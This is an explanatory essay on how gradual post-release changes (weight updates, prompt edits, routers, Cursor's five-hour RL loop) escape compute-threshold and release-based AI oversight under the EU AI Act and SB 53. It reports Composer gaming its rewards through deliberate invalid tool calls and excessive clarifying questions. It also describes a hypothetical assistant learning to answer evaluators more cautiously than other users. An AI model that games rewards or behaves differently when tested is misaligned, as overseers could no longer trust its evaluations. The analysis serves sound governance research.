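# Why trigger-based AI oversight fails when models change gradually

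## What a trigger is and what it assumes

Most oversight of advanced AI models begins with a trigger, an event or measured limit that starts a company's duty to test a model, notify a regulator or publish a report. The trigger may be training a model with more than a set amount of computation, releasing a new version, or reaching a checkpoint in the company's own safety policy. Models also change between triggers, through short rounds of extra training, rewritten instructions, replaced filters and unannounced repairs, and many of these changes start no duty. How much this matters depends on how companies build and deploy language models (the models behind chatbots and coding assistants).

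### From training to service

A language model is a neural network whose response to a piece of text depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. During training, an algorithm measures how far the model's output is from a target and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides development into stages. The first, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and gives the model a broad base of information. Post-training then refines the model by changing its weights further. In fine-tuning, developers train the model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, usually with far less computation than the original training. In reinforcement learning, they reward the model for good outputs and penalise it for bad ones, judging by human preference or, in mathematics and programming, by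 whether the answer is correct.

Users rarely interact with a model on its own. In the report's example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. Such a system usually includes a system prompt, the standing instructions that the provider places before the user's text. It may also include classifiers that block harmful requests or answers, and a router that picks which model handles a request. A provider can change any of these parts, and so what the user gets, without changing any model's weights.

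Programmers call a model by a name that identifies either a snapshot, which is one fixed version, or an alias, which the provider can point to different snapshots over time. Anthropic's documentation page *Model IDs and versioning* gives examples of both. The name claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 is a snapshot, and claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that version. (Anthropic dropped the dates from the next generation on, so claude-sonnet-4-6 looks like an alias but is a snapshot.) OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records updates to the snapshot behind the alias chat-latest on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. A program that used that alias from the start of July to the start of December would have reached four different snapshots without a change to its own code.

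Even a snapshot does not keep the whole system constant. Anthropic keeps the weights behind a model name constant but warns that the router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around them can change, occasionally with minor effects on behaviour. In September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI repaired a fault in how the two models took in images. It kept the models' names and advised customers who work with images to rerun their evaluations.

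### Train, freeze, evaluate, deploy

Most oversight assumes the sequence that *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Freezing means that the weights don't change after training, so testers and users deal with the same model. For example, a government safety institute receives a model from a developer, tests it and writes a report before the model goes into service. The report stays valid until the developer trains a successor, which goes through the same cycle.

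Under continual learning, a model's weights would keep changing after release. The Initiative, a research group at Oxford, imagines a coding assistant whose weights shift each time a user accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion. After six months its weights differ from the ones that evaluators tested, although nobody has released a new version. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) says that current language models are largely static because of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that learns new tasks tends to lose proficiency in old ones. It adds that a model could lose its safety training in the same way. In January 2026 the Initiative judged that continual learning at scale was still some way off for the most advanced models. With online updates, which fall between fixed weights and continual learning, a provider learns new weights from current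 users and puts them into service within hours or days.

### The five pieces

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) sorts thresholds by their metric (risk, capability or computation) and by their function in regulation. A finer division helps show where gradual change gets past a trigger. Any trigger has five parts: a quantity or event that someone measures, a baseline to measure it from, a threshold, a person or body who decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, and the duty that follows if it has.

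The European Union's AI Act provides a simple example, which *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes in detail. The measured quantity is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The baseline is zero, since the count starts with the model's first training run. The threshold is 10^25 floating-point operations. An Nvidia A100 chip running at its full rated speed performs about 1.9 × 10^20 of these in a week, so about 5,300 such chips would reach the threshold in ten weeks. The developer makes the initial count and must notify the European Commission when a model passes the threshold. The Act then presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and the developer must evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, protect it against theft and attack, and report serious incidents.

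The baseline and the decision-maker cause most of the trouble once a model is in service. A baseline of zero makes sense for a new model, but a rule about changes to an existing model needs an earlier version to compare with, and the choice of version can determine whether the duty ever begins. Who decides matters as much. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, compared European and American rules and found that the company itself generally judges whether a change is material. California's SB 53, for instance, requires large developers to describe how they determine when a model is "substantially modified enough to require disclosures", so the developer both sets the threshold and applies it.

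### What has to be true for a trigger to work

A trigger assumes that models change in separate steps, so that someone can measure them at a definite moment, such as a release or the end of a training run. Kwon and Casper describe a model that a company assesses in January and then fine-tunes every day through February while adding tools and new uses. By March its capabilities may differ substantially, but the company owes no disclosure between regular reports if it has classed each day's change as immaterial. Continual learning would also make "training compute" harder to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask whether the term should then include all the computation used to run the model. If it did, almost any heavily used model would eventually pass the compute threshold, which would no longer distinguish powerful models from popular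 ones.

Someone must also be able to see each step. Changes to a publicly sold model can come to light because users complain, researchers run comparisons and journalists report what they find. Kwon and Casper point out that a model used only inside its developer's company produces none of these signals. Gradual change weakens the signals for public models too, because a drift over months, unlike a sudden jump in behaviour, gives users no particular moment at which to complain. Current frameworks also focus on the weights, although many changes occur in the prompts, classifiers and routers around them (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026, *Silent Updates*).

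The remaining assumption is that people use the model that the evaluators tested. The Oxford Martin group offers a thought experiment about a coding assistant that learns from user satisfaction. Some users, most of them honest professionals, object when it declines a request, so it gradually learns to give way. No one has attacked it, and no single update changes much, but the original finding that it refuses to write malware slowly stops being true. The scenario is hypothetical, but it shows how a test result can become outdated even when no one involved in the test made an error. An outsider would struggle to prove that this had happened, because none of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined publishes enough to establish a chain of custody, meaning evidence that the model in service is the one that was evaluated.

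### Why lawmakers and companies use triggers anyway

A numerical threshold is easy to comply with because a developer can estimate before training whether a planned model will cross it, and can budget for the duties that follow. Heim and Koessler centre their case for compute thresholds on this practicality. The figure is easy to calculate and available early, and the firms that rent out the chips can check it. It also rises with the cost of training, which keeps small companies out of scope. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* likewise argues on behalf of startups that a threshold avoids wasting time and money on testing models that are very unlikely to be dangerous.

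Computation is a crude proxy for danger, as critics often point out, but that alone is a weak argument against using it as a trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who oppose compute thresholds, concede that the law routinely relies on proxies. They add that a more direct trigger could backfire, because developers would have a reason not to look for dangerous properties in their models if their duties began only when they found one. Supporters also expect less of the proxy than critics tend to assume. LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* treats the threshold as a filter that prompts closer scrutiny, and calls for a mechanism to update it.

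Most changes are presumably harmless. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, consider what would happen if providers told users about every update. A doctor in the middle of acute care could not realistically read update notes, and a stream of trivial notices would bury the important one. Telling users nothing is no better, because people learn over time when to trust a system, and a silent change can make that experience misleading. Providers can't simply stop updating either, because the world changes and the system becomes outdated. Some threshold for which changes count is therefore hard to avoid, but this argument leaves open which baseline to use and who should apply it.

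### Small, unseen and frequent changes

Discussions of gradual change often run together three problems that have different causes and need different remedies.

Some changes are too small to set off a trigger. Suppose a company must retest its model whenever the share of harmful requests it refuses falls by more than two percentage points from the previous version. If ten updates each lower the share by one point, the company never has to retest, even though the share has fallen by ten points. Announcing every update in full would not help, because the baseline moves with each update. If the rule compared each version with the one the company originally tested, the third update would require a retest.

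A change can be very large even if nobody outside the provider can see it. Abraham and Bucknall count a change as a silent update only if it materially affects what users experience. Their example is an undisclosed change to a safety classifier while the model's weights stay the same. A stricter threshold doesn't help a regulator who never learns that there was a change to measure. Disclosure would help, as would a technical means of checking what the provider is serving.

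Changes can also come too often to test, even when they are large and fully public. The updates to OpenAI's chat-latest came between 43 and 62 days apart, so a four-week evaluation could finish before the next one arrived. If a model received new weights every day, the same evaluation would end with a report on a version 28 updates old. Testing faster helps up to a point, but the Oxford Martin group warns that a model that learns from its interactions would also learn from the tests, and might get better at passing them without getting safer.

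The company Kwon and Casper describe fine-tunes its model daily and in private, so it has all three problems. Comparing the model with a fixed baseline would reveal the accumulated change only if someone did it often enough, and a regulator would still depend on the company for the result.

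## How a model in service changes without a new release

Changes to a model's weights and changes to the software around the model differ in how long they take and in who outside the company could notice.

### Changes to the weights

Companies often start from a finished model instead of training a new one. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, built its Composer 2 model this way. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor took Kimi K2.5, an openly available model with about a trillion weights, continued its pre-training mostly on code, and then used reinforcement learning on simulated programming tasks. In May 2026 Cursor released a successor, which was built from the same saved copy of Kimi's weights, according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*. Cursor announced both releases, but a provider can use the same methods for changes too small to get a name.

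Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the output probabilities of another, the teacher. For Composer 2.5, Cursor used the same model as both student and teacher. When the model tried during training to use a tool that didn't exist, Cursor inserted a reminder listing the available tools and measured how the reminder shifted the model's probabilities. It then adjusted the weights to bring the model closer to those probabilities without the reminder. Although the correction targets one mistake, it changes weights that the model uses for everything else.

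Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, which saves memory and speeds the model up. The model learns nothing from this, but the rounding slightly alters every calculation. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of the infrastructure company Fireworks explains how tiny numerical differences can grow. Models like Kimi contain many groups of weights, called experts, and use only a few of them (eight out of 384 in his example) for each token, a word or piece of a word. A difference in the fifth decimal place can swap one expert for another. Dzhulgakov says such differences usually average out in ordinary use but can ruin a reinforcement learning run.

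New weights can reach the servers within minutes. The full Composer model takes up about a terabyte, but a step of reinforcement learning changes only some of the weights. Cursor and Fireworks therefore send just the differences, which may be a twentieth of the size. The transfer usually takes less than a minute, and the servers pause for about 30 seconds to load the new weights. Unless the provider publishes the weights or announces the update, outsiders can only infer the change from the model's answers.

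### Changes around the weights

A system prompt is text, so a provider can edit it faster than anything else. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code, its programming assistant, to keep final responses to 100 words unless the task required more. It removed the instruction four days later because code quality had suffered, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. The change did not affect programmers who called the same models directly, so an evaluator who tested the models that way would have missed it.

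Some providers publish their system prompts so that outsiders can compare versions, but the published record can be incomplete. xAI, for example, posts the prompts for its chatbot Grok. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, noticed that the published history, which xAI was updating by hand, lacked a line the company had blamed for a run of antisemitic answers.

Safety classifiers and routers are harder to observe because they work between the user's request and the model. Last Week in AI (2026) reported that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, it sent cybersecurity requests to the weaker Opus 4.8 and sent flagged biology requests to Opus 5. Anthropic announced that arrangement. If it later made a classifier slightly more sensitive, more users would get answers from a different model, although the weights of all three models would not have changed.

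Retrieval searches for documents when a request arrives and gives them to the model. Its effect changes whenever someone adds, edits or deletes a document, and that person may work for a customer rather than the provider. With web search, the results change even if neither company changes anything. Other tools let a model act. Composer 2, for example, can edit files and run commands as well as search. A provider that adds a tool may give the model an ability that earlier evaluations did not cover. Users are less likely to notice a change in how an existing tool works than the addition of a new one.

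Providers also decide how much computation a model uses to answer, mainly by setting how much it reasons first. On 4 March 2026 Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning level from high to medium, because long reasoning sometimes made the program appear to freeze. A message in the product explained the change, and users could switch back. Most kept the new default, but after complaints Anthropic restored the old one on 7 April. Anyone who had tested Claude Code at the high setting would have overestimated how capable it was for most users between those dates.

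### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor routinely changes model weights as part of running its product. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, posted by Cursor on 26 March 2026) describes a cycle of reinforcement learning on live users that takes about five hours.

The editor records how users react to Composer's work. Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current checkpoint (a saved version of the weights), converts the reactions into rewards, and uses the rewards to adjust all the weights. Before putting the new checkpoint into service, Cursor runs it through evaluation suites, including CursorBench, a set of tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions. If Cursor finds no significant regression, it gives users the new checkpoint and uses their reactions in the next cycle.

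Cursor updates the model this quickly because reinforcement learning is easier when the feedback concerns the version the developer is training. If Cursor saved up users' reactions for a month, most of them would concern outdated checkpoints, and training would be more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Live feedback is also noisier than feedback from simulated tasks. Dzhulgakov explains that in a simulation, a developer can have the model attempt one task 16 times and compare the attempts. If 12 succeed and earn a reward of 1 while the others earn 0, the average is 0.75. Training can then give each success a weight of +0.25 and each failure a weight of −0.75. A live user provides only one attempt, so Cursor needs a large batch of interactions for every update. Cursor also can't build a model from scratch this way. Federico Cassano, its research lead on Composer 2,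 points out that people won't use a bad model, so they won't supply the feedback to improve it.

Cursor measured the effect with an A/B test, giving different versions to different users and comparing the results. The test covered Composer 1.5 in Auto, the mode where the editor chooses the model. The rate at which Composer's edits stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency, the wait for a response, fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, and Jackson and colleagues report neither the number of users nor a margin of error. The measures also seem close to what the training rewarded, and none concerns safety.

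At its fastest, the loop could produce 134 checkpoints during a four-week outside evaluation. The post mentions no public list of checkpoints, and the only pre-deployment tests it describes are Cursor's own.

### How Composer gamed its rewards

In reward hacking, a model learns to earn reward in a way its developers did not intend. Cursor found two cases in live training. In one, Cursor at first discarded any example that contained an invalid tool call. Composer often has to call tools, for instance to read a file, and it learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not bring a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

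The other case developed more gradually. Part of Composer's reward depended on its edits, so a bad edit could reduce the reward but a clarifying question could not. Composer began to ask questions where an edit was risky. Users often want that, but the reward function did not penalise asking too often, and the share of responses with edits kept falling. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise that share.

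A reviewer who read individual answers might well have found nothing wrong, because a clarifying question is often a sensible reply. The problem was how the rate of these questions changed across many checkpoints. Jackson and colleagues attribute the discovery to monitoring and do not say whether the evaluation suites detected anything.

Cursor argues that live training makes reward hacking more likely but also more likely to be caught. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. During simulated training, for instance, Composer 2.5 recovered the signature of a deleted function from a leftover cache file. But real users notice when their work doesn't get done. This argument assumes that the rewards capture what users want, and in both of Cursor's cases they did not. It also covers only the failures that users mind, and someone who gets help with a cyberattack may be satisfied.

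### CodeBot and continual learning

Each Composer checkpoint stays fixed for a few hours and goes through tests before users get it. CodeBot, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's hypothetical coding assistant, has neither safeguard because it learns while serving users. Before its release, evaluators find that it gives only limited help with known security flaws.

CodeBot's capabilities then drift as security researchers discuss flaws with it for legitimate reasons. It learns more about how to exploit those flaws, although nobody set out to teach it that. The evaluators' finding that it gave limited help with exploiting flaws becomes outdated.

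CodeBot also refuses less over time. Suppose that 98 of every 100 users who object to a refusal have a legitimate purpose. If CodeBot then complies, it satisfies all 100, and the feedback from the two who mean harm looks the same as the rest. Training on satisfaction alone therefore rewards CodeBot for complying with all of them. CodeBot might also learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions that evaluators ask and answer those more cautiously, in which case new tests could miss the change.

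The Composer case supports part of this story, because user feedback steadily pushed a model in service in a direction its developer had not intended. But Composer drifted towards doing less, while the worry is that CodeBot would do more. Cursor's post also contains no evidence about refusals of harmful requests.

Memory doesn't change a model's weights, though from the outside it can look like continual learning. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that when Claude recalls something about a user, it looks the fact up in a separate database. If something goes wrong, an operator can delete a harmful document or a false memory, but the Initiative says nobody yet knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights.

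Some writers use "continual learning" to cover more than updates to a model's weights. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* also counts memory and an agent's revisions of its own instructions. *Learning on the Job* (2026) applies the term to agents that learn from feedback after deployment while their weights stay frozen. Such an agent could drift too, though an overseer with access could read its notes and instructions.

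### What is deployed and what is research

In January 2026 the Initiative judged that continual learning at scale had not reached the most advanced models, and this still appears to be true in December. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a paper from November, describes the usual practice as training a model once, freezing it and deploying it. No leading developer has announced a general-purpose model whose weights change as it talks to users, but providers disclose little about their updates, so the lack of an announcement is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be.

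Composer is the clearest public example of online updates, but it is uncertain whether Cursor still makes them. SpaceX has since renamed the product Grok Build (Smith, 2026, *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*). Its newer models learn from users through ordinary releases. Cursor's *Grok 4.5* says that the training data included trillions of tokens from developers' sessions with AI agents. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* describes a separate release with its own reinforcement learning run and model card, and does not mention real-time learning. Cassano expects the interval between updates to lengthen rather than keep shrinking, because agents are taking on longer tasks and users will take longer to react to the results.

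Several research projects would bring a model's learning and its use in service closer together. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a repeated cycle in which a developer deploys a model, collects records of its work, extracts lessons from them and trains those lessons into the weights. Google Research's *Introducing Nested Learning* proposes models whose parts update at different rates.

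*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) addresses a problem CodeBot would face. Its method learns from logs of a user's request, the model's answer and the user's next message. That next message may imply several changes that suit different circumstances, or give no reliable basis for any lasting change, so the method is designed to limit each lesson to the conditions where it applies. If this worked reliably, the model could learn from a penetration tester's objection to a refusal without becoming more compliant with everyone else.

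The November paper goes further and uses no training pipeline. In its experiments, a model with 27 billion weights diagnosed its own failures in a single conversation and edited the weights behind them. In one version, the model checked each edit on practice problems before submitting it, and every edited version it submitted replaced the model in use. Its accuracy improved significantly on problems it had not seen. Because the method involves no training run, such an edit might add nothing to a developer's count of training compute.

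## Training-compute thresholds and many small training runs

Two laws use training compute to decide which models need closer oversight. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), and California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26. Both laws add at least some later training to the original run, so a series of small runs can push a model over either threshold. But once a model has crossed a threshold, further training doesn't trigger it again.

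### What each law counts

The AI Act refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training. A recital (an explanatory passage before the articles of an EU law) lists pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training examples produced by a model) as part of this computation. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out how the Commission will apply the Act, although only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret it authoritatively.

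Under the guidelines, a developer must count all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities, in particular any that adjusted its weights. If the developer generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best ten, the computation behind all 100 counts. If it starts from existing weights, the computation used to train them counts too. The developer can leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of separate reward models, which score outputs during reinforcement learning.

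Developers can estimate the total training compute of many large language models with the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D, where P is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. In one of the Commission's examples, a model with 3.8 billion weights trained on 3.3 trillion tokens took about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The number of weights normally stays the same in later training, so a later run on a tenth as many tokens adds about a tenth as much compute.

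The developer must estimate the total before the large pre-training run starts, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the threshold. If the estimate is below the threshold, the developer must keep monitoring its compute throughout the model's lifecycle. For a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, three later runs of 4 × 10^23 each would bring the total to 1.02 × 10^25, and the third would trigger notification. The recital mentions only methods used "prior to deployment", which leaves some doubt about whether training after release counts, but the instruction to monitor the whole lifecycle suggests that the Commission would count it. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

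The California Legislature's statute *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) is more explicit about later training. It counts compute from the original run and from "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model, and the count continues after release. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP would therefore cross the threshold on the third additional run of 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Its developer would then have to report critical safety incidents and, if its annual revenue exceeded $500 million, publish and follow a safety framework.

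These totals can only rise, so a model crosses each threshold once. Adding up runs can bring a model into the law's scope after release, but it has no further effect on a model that was over the threshold from the start, however much its developer trains it afterwards. In California, the duty to publish a new report on such a model depends on whether the developer has "substantially modified" it, a test with no FLOP threshold.

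### The one-third rule

The Commission treats a model's original provider differently from other companies that change the model. It considers the lifecycle to begin with the large pre-training run, and it regards any later training by the provider or on its behalf, whatever its size and whether before or after release, as work on the same model.

An earlier draft of the guidelines was stricter. The law firm Mason Hayes & Curran explained in *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines* that a company using more than a third of the original compute to change its own model would have created a distinct new model. Orrick's comparison of the two texts in *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) points out that the final version applies the one-third test only to companies that modify someone else's model.

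When the provider updates its own model, it must still keep the documentation current. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must also assess that risk continuously, and more thoroughly at regular intervals and before key decisions. These duties don't depend on the size of any training run, but the compute rules don't determine when a series of small updates calls for a full re-evaluation.

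A company that modifies someone else's model, called a downstream modifier, becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats using more than a third of the original model's training compute for the modification as an indicator of such a change. If a customer fine-tunes a model through the original provider's service, which of them counts as the modifier may depend on who controls the weights.

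If a downstream company can't be expected to know how much compute the original model took and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold. For a model with systemic risk, that is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For other general-purpose models, it is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22, because the Commission generally regards a language model as general-purpose above 10^23.

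A company that crosses the threshold must document its modification, but not the whole model. If the original model posed systemic risk, the company must also notify the Commission and take on the additional duties for such models.

In 2025 the European Commission expected few modifications to be this large, and its FAQ describes them as exceptional. Cursor's models have since far exceeded the one-third threshold. A Cursor vice-president said that about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from the Kimi base model, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Cursor's own training therefore used about three times as much compute as the base model, or nine times the threshold. For Composer 2.5, Cursor's share rose to 85%, according to the newsletter post *Model Drop* (2026).

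The rule works less well for updates like those in Cursor's five-hour loop. Cursor has not published how much compute each update uses, but if each used 0.1% of the original total, no single update would come close to the one-third threshold. Together, they would pass it on the 334th update, after about ten weeks.

### Five small runs

Suppose an original model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so the one-third threshold is 10^25. Five later runs use 4 × 10^24 each, about 13% of the original compute. Together they use 2 × 10^25, or two-thirds of the original. Whether they count as crossing the threshold depends on who carries out the runs and whether anyone adds up their compute.

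| Who trains the model | Method of counting | Largest figure compared with the 10^25 line | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One downstream company | Each run singly | 4 × 10^24 | The company never becomes a provider |
| One downstream company | All its runs together | 2 × 10^25 | The company becomes a provider on the third run, at 1.2 × 10^25 |
| Five downstream companies, one run each | Each company's runs together | 4 × 10^24 | No company becomes a provider |
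| The original provider | The one-third rule does not apply | None | The model stays the same model, and the provider's existing duties continue |

The guidelines do not make clear whether a downstream company should add up the compute from its runs. They refer to the compute used for "the modification", in the singular, which most naturally means counting each run separately. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the guidelines do not address modifications that reach the one-third threshold over time. But it advises companies to keep a running total, because the Act counts compute cumulatively elsewhere and emphasizes responsibility over a model's whole lifecycle. The Commission's definition of training compute for models with systemic risk is also cumulative.

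A company that split one planned project into five training runs would have a weak argument for counting them separately. It is less clear whether five unrelated changes made over two years should be counted together. There is no basis in the guidelines for adding together the runs of independent companies.

Independent companies could together produce a large change even if each makes only a small one. Suppose each of the five builds on the version that the previous company released. The last version has had 2 × 10^25 FLOP of additional training, but no company has contributed more than 4 × 10^24. If "the original model" meant the version each company received, the threshold would also rise with each release. The fifth company would start from a model trained with a total of 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so its threshold would be about 1.5 × 10^25.

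The fallback rule would reverse this result, because if the five companies could neither learn nor estimate the original model's training compute, their threshold would be 3.3 × 10^24, and each would cross it with a single run. The same training would therefore create either five new providers or none, depending on whether the original developer had disclosed its compute.

Measurement error also makes it uncertain which run crosses the one-third line. The Commission accepts estimates within 30%, so an original model reported at 3 × 10^25 might have taken between 2.1 and 3.9 × 10^25. The true line could then be as low as 7 × 10^24, which the second run would cross, or as high as 1.3 × 10^25, which only the fourth would. That error is tolerable when deciding whether a huge training run deserves attention, but it is larger than two of the example's small runs combined.

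When a modification falls below the compute threshold, Orrick infers that the original provider stays responsible for the modified model, unless the modifier sells it under its own name. The provider may not know what the modifier did, because the Act doesn't require modifiers to tell it. Orrick therefore suggests contracts with reporting duties and audit rights. Such terms are harder to attach to openly licensed models, which can lose exemptions under the Act if their licences restrict modification too much.

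### Why compute is a poor measure of change

Even a perfect running total would measure only how much training a model had received, not how the training had changed it. A company could use the same 10^23 FLOP to improve a model's Welsh or to make it refuse fewer requests. The amount of compute also would not have revealed Composer's drift towards clarifying questions.

Large gains can also take little compute. Heim and Koessler cite Davidson and colleagues (2023), among others, who found that improvements made after pre-training, including fine-tuning and better ways of using a finished model, could be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. According to Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Davidson and colleagues estimated that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for pre-training. In the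 worked example, 1% would be 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and a company could make 33 such changes before their total reached the one-third line.

More recent cases extend the range in both directions. Cursor used several times as much compute for its own training as had gone into the base model. In the November 2026 experiments, a model improved by editing its own weights, without any training run. Any fixed conversion from compute to capability would be badly wrong for at least one of these cases.

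Distillation creates a different gap, because a smaller model can inherit abilities from a teacher model while the compute used to develop them counts only toward the teacher's total. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation and related methods can reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability by up to about tenfold. But in one comparison they present, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold reduction. They describe how a developer could train a teacher above the threshold, keep it off the market and sell only a distilled student below the threshold.

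The Commission's guidelines, published five months later, leave this gap open. A developer does not have to count the compute used to train a parent model toward the student's total. The compute used to generate private examples with the parent does count, but it may be far less than the compute used to train the parent. The hidden parent could still fall under the EU rules, because a model counts as on the market if its developer uses it in internal processes that are essential to a product. It is debatable whether producing training data for a student meets that description.

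Using more computation when a model runs, known as inference compute, can also raise performance without changing the weights. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) offers a rule of thumb that each tenfold increase in inference compute is worth about a fivefold (10^0.7) increase in pre-training compute. By this rule, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute would perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26 FLOP. Its training compute would be below both legal thresholds, but it would perform like a model above them.

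Ord cautions that many methods stop helping after a certain point, and that extra computation helps most with tasks such as mathematics and programming, where someone can check the answer. A provider might therefore raise a model to a new level on a few important tasks and barely improve it on the rest. When Ord wrote, developers were quickly pushing back the point at which performance levels off.

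Providers can change how much computation a model uses for a typical answer by adjusting a setting, without adding to any training total. Anthropic did this in spring 2026, when it lowered and then restored Claude Code's default reasoning level. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the EU's threshold, a revoked American order and Britain's voluntary approach, and found that none of them imposed a duty based on inference compute.

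### Thresholds as a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend a more modest use of compute. They would use a threshold to select the few models that deserve a closer look, then use capability tests to decide what precautions each one needs. The US Environmental Protection Agency works in a similar way. It first checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and makes a full ecological assessment only if it does. The general principle is that a crude measure should lead only to light and provisional duties.

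On this view, most of the objections above are reasons to limit the role of thresholds. A developer using the same methods cannot easily cut training compute without losing capability. Ansari, who is much more critical of compute-based regulation, also accepts training thresholds as a useful pre-screen.

Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute, which would leave out every small run that follows. They give three reasons. First, the scaling laws that link compute to performance describe pre-training, not fine-tuning. Second, fine-tuning used little compute when they wrote in 2024, usually about 1% of the pre-training amount and at most about 14% in the cases they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. Third, developers and their customers fine-tune models so often that measuring each version again would be a heavy burden.

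Cursor's figures have weakened the second reason. The third combines two tasks that require very different amounts of work. A developer that logs its chip use can add each run to a total automatically, even if it makes several updates a day, but repeating a full safety evaluation each time would be impractical. A running total could therefore be easy to keep, provided that each addition did not trigger a new evaluation.

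For models that have already passed the filter, Heim and Koessler recommend repeating capability evaluations periodically and for each new model family. They thus rely on periodic evaluations, rather than the threshold, to detect accumulated change.

A compute threshold used as a filter also needs adjusting as the field changes. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed the EU threshold in the coming months and that the Commission had not committed to an update. The Commission had listed a review among its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), and in September Ansari still recorded 10^25 as the figure in force.

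*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) mentions a proposal to raise the systemic-risk threshold to 10^26 FLOP. For modifiers who don't know the original model's compute, this would raise the fallback line for some models and lower it for others. If the original model still posed systemic risk, the line would rise to 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP. But the Act would no longer presume that the original model in the example, at 3 × 10^25 FLOP, posed systemic risk. Unless the Commission classed it as a systemic-risk model on other grounds, the fallback line for its modifiers would drop to 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and any one of the five runs would cross it.

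### Whether the proposed repairs catch accumulation

Pistillo and Villalobos wrote their main proposal for the since-revoked American order. They would count fine-tuning towards a threshold once it exceeded 15% of the original training compute, "in one instance or in the aggregate". That wording addresses the question the Commission left open.

Pistillo and Villalobos derive the 15% from a scaling law for pre-training, which relates compute to test loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Loss varies by about 1% between repeated training runs, so they look for a 2% improvement, which is unlikely to be chance. Under the scaling law, loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15. Reducing loss by 2% therefore takes 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times as much compute, an increase of 14.4%, which they round up to 15%.

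In the worked example, 15% of the original compute is 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP. One run of 4 × 10^24 falls just short, but a second brings the total to 8 × 10^24. A single company that added up its runs under both rules would therefore cross the 15% line one run before the Commission's one-third line. Pistillo and Villalobos also propose that developers report crossing the 15% line. Without that reporting requirement, their proposal would change little here, because the model's total of 5 × 10^25 would still be below the American threshold of 10^26.

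The derivation has two weaknesses as a test for gradual change. It applies a pre-training law to fine-tuning, although Heim and Koessler argue that the evidence for such laws does not cover it. It also measures how well a model predicts general text on average, while the changes that matter most for safety may be narrow. A model could become much more willing to help with cyberattacks with almost no change in its test loss. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite a method that drastically improved performance on some tasks using 0.1% to 1% of the pre-training compute.

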